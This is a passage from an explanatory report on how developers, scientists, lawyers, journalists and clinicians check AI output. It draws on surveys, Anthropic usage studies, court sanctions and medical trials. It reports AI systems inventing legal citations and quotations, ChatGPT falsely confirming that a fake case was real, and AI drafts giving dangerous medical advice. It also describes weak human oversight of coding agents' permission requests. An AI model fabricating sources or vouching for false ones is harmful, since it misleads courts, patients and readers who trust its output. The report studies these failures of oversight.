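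Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these 105 developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The 61% includes anyone who is often casual about at least one of the seven types of action, so it makes developers look more careless than the figures for individual types do. Those range from 36% for connecting to the internet and other outside services to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Approving a familiar, harmless step at a glance is sensible, but it is harder to defend for sensitive files, where one bad decision can expose a company's secrets.

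The habit of inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed, did carry over from code to actions. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to quickly approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. They may be more careful in general. But a diff also shows a reviewer exactly what changed, while a permission request may show only a command whose effects the developer has to work out.

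Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

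The survey can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, and such an effect would be odd. Developers who approve freely may run into more incidents, or may work in places where people talk about them more. The group that knew of no incidents was also small, with 46 people. Still, people who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types. If awareness of risk were enough to make developers read permission requests, both the people who knew of incidents and those who worked on these systems should have reported less.

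Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the approval requests they did get, and they did not compensate with closer review or extra safeguards. Only 20% of the sample logged or audited what their agents had done, so most would have trouble finding out afterwards what they had allowed.

All of this is self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The main results went in the same direction for people recruited through social media and referrals as for those recruited through a paid research site, which is somewhat reassuring.

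### Is automatic approval neglect, or a different way of supervising?

Many developers let their agents act without asking for approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied usage records from Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

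Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so letting it run without approving each step may not be complacency. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' list of user roles, this is a move from approver towards observer.

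In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). A developer who approves steps one at a time can miss this kind of problem, because each step may be harmless even when the whole plan is wrong.

People who know their subject also hand over more work and get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. When the analysis rated a user as an expert in the task, each message led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated intermediate or above ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared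 with 15% for novice sessions.

However, a Claude model rated people's expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so it is unsurprising that the people it rated as experts supervised well. A session counted as a success if the person got what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, so a session in which the agent exposed a password could still count.

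The interruptions are also weak evidence of careful watching. The two trends are averages for users at each level of experience, so the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the records don't show whether they were watching those turns. When people did step in, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 34% said they intervene because an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command.

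Watching an agent work is a reasonable way to keep a project on course, because a developer can usually undo a bad design, but a deletion or leak may be over before anyone can react. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Permission requests are most useful before these actions, but a developer who turns on full automatic approval no longer gets them.

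The value of permission requests depends on how well people answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most permission requests are for safe, routine steps that an attentive user would also approve, so the 97% doesn't prove that people click without reading. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach, but the 39% does at least show that they are willing to say no.

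Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Attention tends to fall during long, uneventful monitoring, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether any one person became less careful.

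Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people handle the prompts badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own projects might well catch more, although they would also see far more harmless requests for every dangerous one. The exact figure probably won't carry over to ordinary work, but with a catch rate this low, it is hard to assume that developers who approve each step by hand are supervising closely. Some of the neglect that people associate with automatic approval may also occur with manual approval.

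### How do scientists check AI-written analyses?

Many scientists who aren't software developers write code to clean data, run statistics and draw graphs. They usually have no colleague whose job is to review it. Their code can also be harder to check than most developers' code, because a scientist analysing new data often doesn't know what the right answer looks like, whereas a programmer building a payment page knows what it should do.

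O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected accounts from researchers in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them in the United States. Each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. In the 506 usable accounts, people mentioned these checks most often, along with two that are standard in professional software:

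| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph or other image it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or another expert | 2.0% |

A script can run without crashing and still drop half the patients from a dataset or mix up grams and kilograms. A stronger check is to try the code on a case with a known answer, but only 7.5% of accounts mentioned comparing the output with an earlier or known result. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because people answered in their own words and may have left out checks they did. For instance, people who looked at a graph must have run the code, but they were counted as running it only if they said so.

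O'Brien and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output, and found no reliable link between that confidence and the checks people described. People felt more confident if they trusted the tool or thought they could have done the task alone. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves and experienced ones did the opposite, but both groups reported much the same checks. A scientist's assurance that they have checked an analysis is therefore of little use unless they also explain how they checked it.

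People seem to choose what to check first based on what they can read and what they doubt. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 professional analysts, who usually began by asking what the AI had done and considered whether the results made sense once something looked wrong. Those comfortable with code read it directly, while others preferred explanations in ordinary language. Starting with the procedure can reveal a wrong method even when the result looks fine. But analysts who examine the data only after they become suspicious may miss a sound method applied to the wrong column.

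Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an AI agent for scientific work, on their own data. The biologists study how cells are arranged in tissue, using software that draws a boundary around each cell in a microscope image and measures what is inside. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work. With the original image on screen, a biologist can see at once whether a computed boundary follows the edge of a real cell, which a table of measurements can't show.

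The agent's output was not easy to check. None of the 75 visualisations it produced across the ten sessions was interactive, so the biologists could not zoom in on a doubtful cell or switch between markers. Four of them opened the data in napari, a separate image viewer. One got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt, because the script and the settings needed changes. That biologist took the trouble while studying their own tissue samples with researchers watching, but a scientist working alone to a deadline might have settled for the static picture.

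Eight of the ten also had difficulty following what the agent was doing. After the agent gave one biologist a processed image, it carried on with something else, and the biologist decided to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The biologist looked through the files and logs the agent had left, then opened the image in napari and concluded that the agent had done the job correctly.

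## What do errors found after publication show about checking in law, consulting and the press?

Lawyers have left the most detailed public record of AI errors that got past a professional. Their opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes in their filings, and judges often explain in writing what went wrong.

### How many invented citations have courts found?

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York that relied on at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an opinion.

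The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. A decision normally qualifies if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, including false quotations from real cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most of the cases are from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

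A count like this gives no error rate, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers became less careful. If AI-assisted filings also became about 15 times as common between 2024 and 2025, lawyers may have checked them equally well in both years.

The total is too low even as a count of escaped errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations* (2026), a post on a law blog, points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The blog's founder, Eugene Volokh, believes that thousands may be escaping notice. But Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Both could be right, since a few thousand more would still be a tiny share of the tens of millions of cases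 that US courts receive each year.

New cases may be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, which would reduce missed errors even if lawyers checked no more than before. Some of the fall is probably due to cases being added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 cases in it date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise.

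### Who files them, and what happens to the filers?

Most of the filers are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. Many in the first group can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Judges often make allowances for this. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), New York's state courts have not imposed big fines on people who represent themselves.

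Penalties for lawyers vary widely. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries. These payments, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes another 2025 case, which cost one lawyer $10,000 and the lawyer's firm $49,500 after a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law 14 times.

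The size of a penalty does not reliably show how badly a lawyer checked, because judges also punish how lawyers respond when an error is found. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

### What check do judges say was missing?

Judges usually say that the lawyer should have read the cited cases. In a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. The judge objected to the lawyer submitting cases without reading them, not to the use of AI, and said this would have broken the rules even if the lawyer's whole explanation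 was true. After the lawyer filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered judgment against the client. The lawyer later had to pay almost $39,000 in fees and costs.

A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in a brief written with Claude. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

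In *Mata*, too, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Software that looks up each citation in court records can catch an invented case, but a chatbot that only rereads the brief has no records to check it against.

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v Haringey*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to nonexistent cases. The client had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as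 it does when they rely on a trainee's work. The judges said that guidance alone was not enough and asked the leaders of the profession for practical measures.

By September 2026, a barrister's tracker listed 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases of false citations generated by AI (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

### How did invented cases get through a firm with a checking policy?

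The order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes in unusual detail how the errors were missed. The lawyers worked for Butler Snow, a large firm that was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's claim. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such cases, says the firm had required written approval and independent verification for AI use since June 2023.

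In May 2025, the firm filed two motions with five false citations between them. Each motion went through the same steps:

| Step | What happened | Why the errors got through |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A lawyer wrote the motion and sent it to two supervising partners | The draft did not yet contain the false citations |
| Partner's revisions | One partner asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them | The partner knew the firm's policy but did not look the cases up |
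| Final draft | The drafter added the revisions and checked grammar and typing errors | The drafter did not normally check citations that supervisors had added |
| Approval | The same partner approved the first motion; both partners received the second and asked for no changes | Nobody compared the citations with a legal database |
| Signing and filing | The drafter signed and filed the motion | The drafter vouched for cases that neither the drafter nor the partner had read |

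The prisoner's lawyers reported the problem eight days after the first filing. The judge then searched for the citations and couldn't find them either.

Law firms design review mainly for senior lawyers to catch junior lawyers' mistakes. In this case, a partner introduced the errors after the junior lawyer had finished the draft. The junior lawyer reviewed the partner's changes, but looked for the wrong kind of error and didn't know the changes came from ChatGPT. In the second motion, the partner's additions were also harder to spot because they were in plain text instead of marked as changes.

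Three of the five citations used the name of a real case, so searching for the case names would not have been enough. One, *United States v. Baker*, was about a criminal sentence, not the discovery rights the motion cited it for. A checker would have had to open the case, or at least look up the full reference.

The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of the three was the other supervising partner, who led the practice group and said they had been too busy to review the first motion. The judge did not sanction the firm, and wrote that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct" (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*). A firm can have a policy that satisfies a judge and still file motions citing invented cases if no one does the check the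 policy requires.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the US, filed a bankruptcy motion with AI errors in April 2026 despite having several safeguards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the firm's letter of apology. Lawyers had to finish two training modules before they could use AI, and the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. The letter says that lawyers did not follow the AI policy and that the citation review missed the errors.

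Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm in the case, spotted the AI hallucinations in Sullivan & Cromwell's documents. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections across several documents. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review also missed errors that the firm believes people made by hand, so the review failed to catch more than AI errors. The letter doesn't identify who did the review or what they looked at, so we can't tell whether they skipped the check or did it badly.

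### What if the senior lawyer doesn't know that AI was used?

In the Massachusetts case *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), a lawyer filed documents that an associate and two recent law graduates had worked on. The documents cited invented cases. The lawyer knew little about AI and had not meant to mislead anyone. The judge accepted the lawyer's apology but imposed a $2,000 penalty. In ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, the law professor Leslie Levin says that a lawyer generally can't tell from a brief whether someone used AI to write it.

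This is a problem for supervisors who decide how closely to read based on how the work was done. Before chatbots, a senior lawyer checking a junior's brief could reasonably focus on whether it described its cases fairly, because made-up cases were "basically unheard of," as Volokh told the Los Angeles Times. A supervisor who doesn't know that AI was used may still be looking for the mistakes that people used to make.

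Asking lawyers whether they used AI for research can miss errors that AI introduces during editing. A Maryland firm found its cases in Westlaw, a standard legal database, and then used an AI tool to edit the briefs. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that the tool introduced errors into quotations. The lawyers could truthfully have said they did the research without AI. Even if they had checked every quotation before the edit, they could still have filed false ones.

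Checking the final version of every citation is safer, whether a person or an AI produced it. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that a boss early in his career checked associates' work by pulling every case from the library shelves. That method would catch an invented case even if the boss knew nothing about ChatGPT. But it is slow, and Pera doesn't check every case himself, though he accepts responsibility for any errors that result.

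The ABA Journal's headline links fake citations to younger lawyers and suggests that a lack of oversight is the cause, but the article relies on expert opinions and one case and doesn't compare error rates by age. At Butler Snow, the lawyer who used ChatGPT was a partner.

### Have judges made the same mistake?

Two federal judges withdrew rulings containing AI errors in July 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT, against his policy, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

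In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also contained made-up quotations from the law. Wingate told court administrators that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft had not "gone through the standard review process", according to Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*.

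Publishing a draft by accident differs from Butler Snow's failure because the draft skipped the normal review. But an accidental release can't fully explain the Mississippi errors, since Wingate's replacement order also cited a ruling that does not exist. In October 2026, an appeals court gave the case to another judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge admitted issuing an order with two invented citations after using ChatGPT for research.

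Judges can also miss errors in lawyers' filings. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two invented cases. The other side's law firm failed to notice and repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed (Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should never trust AI* (2026)). The first lawyer, the opposing firm and the judge may each have assumed that another had looked up the cases, though the opposing firm had the strongest motive to check.

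### What happens without an opponent to look for errors?

Consultants, journalists and researchers usually have no opponent who is paid to find fault with their work, so their errors may go unnoticed until a reader happens to recognize them.

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book Rudge had never heard of. The report also cited other works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used an AI model for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

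The false references had passed both Deloitte's checks and the department's before publication. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a reference cited for it is false. But the references were supposed to let readers judge the argument for themselves, and the people who approved them had evidently not opened them all.

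Errors in news can spread faster and be easier to spot. In September 2023, Norway's largest newspaper, VG, published an AI summary saying the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the AI had misread a word. The sports editor apologised. An opinion article in Social Europe, by a writer who works with Norwegian newspapers, says newsrooms kept the summaries but added a human check. At the papers the writer works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

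AI news summaries should be among the easier AI outputs to check, because they are short and editors can compare them with the original story. An editor who did so would almost certainly notice a false report of a shooting. The article's greater concern is that an editor who has found nothing wrong for a month will read less carefully, which is plausible given how often people miss rare targets in visual searches. However, the article gives no figures for how many errors editors catch or miss, so it shows that newsrooms introduced a check but not whether the check works.

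Research papers are a rare case where the total number of documents is known. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It reported 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Several expert reviewers had judged each paper, but reviewers mostly assess methods and results and rarely look up every reference. The authors were better placed to notice the errors because they were supposed to have read the works they cited.

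The 1% still isn't an error rate for AI-assisted papers, because nobody knows how many of the authors used AI to prepare their references. If half did, about 2% of their papers contained an invented reference. The figure is also weak evidence of how many papers had false results, since, as the conference's organisers pointed out, a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research.

### Are less obvious errors escaping too?

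Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal documents company, of 3,609 AI errors in US court cases. About 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented a real case, and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are easy to find, but a lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed almost half of these errors.

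The true proportion of subtle errors is probably higher, since courts are more likely to notice the obvious ones. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that an AI-written argument can hurt the client even if it cites only real cases and quotes them accurately. The other side then has no reason to complain, and the judge has nothing to sanction. Better AI could also reduce the number of invented cases faster than the number of bad arguments. Charlotin's falling totals would then make the remaining problem look smaller than it is.

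Correcting the visible part of an error can make the rest harder to find. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of cases. The lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI and not verified the citations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that they filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. Readers then had no exact quotations to search for in the cases.

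## How do doctors and nurses check AI drafts and advice?

Patients usually can't tell when the advice they get is wrong, so they depend on a doctor or nurse to catch the AI's mistakes. Clinicians now check AI output mainly when they reply to patients' messages, write up visits and make diagnoses.

### Do doctors catch errors in drafted replies?

Patients of many US hospitals can message their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help staff with these messages. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, editing them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible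 blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts. On average, they missed about two-thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Five noticed the problem with a reply about a child.

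Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have overlooked the same warning signs when writing their own replies. They also didn't know the patients. A doctor who remembers that a child has diabetes might react differently to a message about vomiting.

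### How often do clinicians use the drafts?

Hospital clinicians leave most AI drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, staff used only 2.6% with few or no edits. Overall use later rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. In the pilot with 12% use, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool, and over 90% of the nurses thought it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. The pilots measured how much nurses used and liked the drafts, but not how many errors they caught.

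A low rate of use for AI drafts doesn't mean that staff read and rejected the rest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians kept a meaningful part of the AI draft in about 25% of replies, which is close to the American figures. They started from the draft more often, 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they replaced nearly all of its text.

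Choosing which drafts to use is a kind of check. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had an AI judge look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford Health Care. The judge found an average of 0.27 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't. The unused drafts were more likely to answer the patient's question incompletely or include another patient's data. Biro's catch rate doesn't apply to every draft a hospital produces, because clinicians never send many of the worst ones.

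Chen and colleagues also found that some subtle errors, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. One would expect this if people reject drafts that look wrong. But the judge flagged only 36 errors in the used drafts, so differences of about one percentage point could be due to a single message. The judge also found only 58% of the errors that a doctor identified in a sample of 100 drafts, and more than half of its labels did not match the doctor's.

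### Why do doctors leave drafts unedited?

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit an AI draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They averaged 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds when they wrote replies themselves. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds each, so correcting a draft saved almost no time.

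The same figures imply that the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone. That is enough time to read the question and a reply of around 60 words, but not to look anything up. They probably didn't need to look much up, because each performed at least ten cataract operations a week. They caught a draft that wrongly said no needle goes into the eye, and another that said patients should fast for six hours when two were enough.

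The doctors were less strict about advice they merely disagreed with. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left "1 week" in the AI's draft because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

Even so, other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those their colleagues had written from scratch. Light editing can be reasonable when most drafts are good and the person checking them is an expert. The doctors in Biro's study also edited lightly, but they had to notice that a routine-sounding message described an emergency.

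### What do clinicians correct in AI-written visit notes?

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians edit most of these notes before signing them, and they edit the assessment and plan most heavily, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some use the AI's text only for the sections they consider reliable.

Most of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes concern substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed notes from 200 visits and found that clinicians most often changed lab tests and other orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and changed language style much less often (7.2%). Clinicians evidently read these notes for content, but their corrections don't show which errors they missed.

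The most useful figure on errors that remain after review comes from *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fall of almost 90% is far better than the doctors managed in Biro's simulation. A clinician has just heard the conversation and can compare the note with their own memory of it.

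Some errors are also easy to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch-speaking clinic reports that its AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. It also wrote "continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note after a patient described their cancer treatment.

The speech-recognition figure may be too optimistic for current scribes, which also select and summarise what people said. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe can attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. It can record a doctor's question about chest pain as a symptom the patient reported, or a parent's illness as the patient's own. These errors are hard to notice because the note still reads naturally, and omissions are even harder to notice.

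Researchers have rarely measured how long this review takes. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The cardiology clinic reported about 30% less documentation time per visit in its first evaluation. That reduction could come from less typing, less checking or both, so a hospital that wants to know whether staff still check drafts would also have to count the errors in signed notes.

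### What happens when the AI suggests the wrong diagnosis?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

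Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the other three. The errors therefore lowered accuracy considerably, but most of the diagnoses were still correct.

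The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone took it, or whether an AI that is often wrong is worse than no AI, because the comparison group had good AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the same team with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

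Planted errors may differ from those an AI makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI's own mistakes. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then looked at the AI's answer and its cited sources before deciding whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

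In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%), but much depended on what they thought of the sources:

| Doctor's view of the AI's sources | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
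| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Checking sources is normally one of the better ways to check an AI. In this study, it seems to have protected doctors when the sources plainly didn't fit, but misled them when the sources appeared to fit. However, the doctors weren't randomly assigned supportive sources. Those the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate the advice and the sources separately.

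The AI also seems to have been more accurate than the doctors checking it. On 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, the published figures imply that it was right about 87% of the time. Like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the doctors would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer than by using their own judgment.

Noticing that an answer is weak doesn't always help a doctor find a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received biased answers from a language model tended to rate them as neutral or poor. Yet their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem. The blood diseases were rare, so many of the doctors may have had no better diagnosis in mind.

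### Does a duty to sign off produce a real check?

The Dutch hospital made review compulsory, as its software wouldn't send a draft until a clinician had opened the reply. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft took 53 seconds between last viewing the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then spent less time writing, so both groups took about the same total time (153 and 157 seconds). Hu and colleagues also describe a trial in which access to drafts increased reading time without reducing reply time.

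These times suggest that clinicians read the drafts they use. But 19 extra seconds is only about enough to read a typical draft of 53 words, and leaves little time to open the patient's records. The rule ensured that somebody looked at each message, but couldn't make them consider a diagnosis that the draft had left out.

Sign-off works best when clinicians already have something independent to compare with the AI's output. For a visit note, they have their memory of the conversation. The dermatologists had their own answer, and the eye surgeons had given the same advice many times. The doctors in Biro's study had only the patient's message, so to notice the ketoacidosis they had to diagnose the child as if there were no draft. That takes much of the effort the draft was supposed to save.

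### Are experts better at catching errors?

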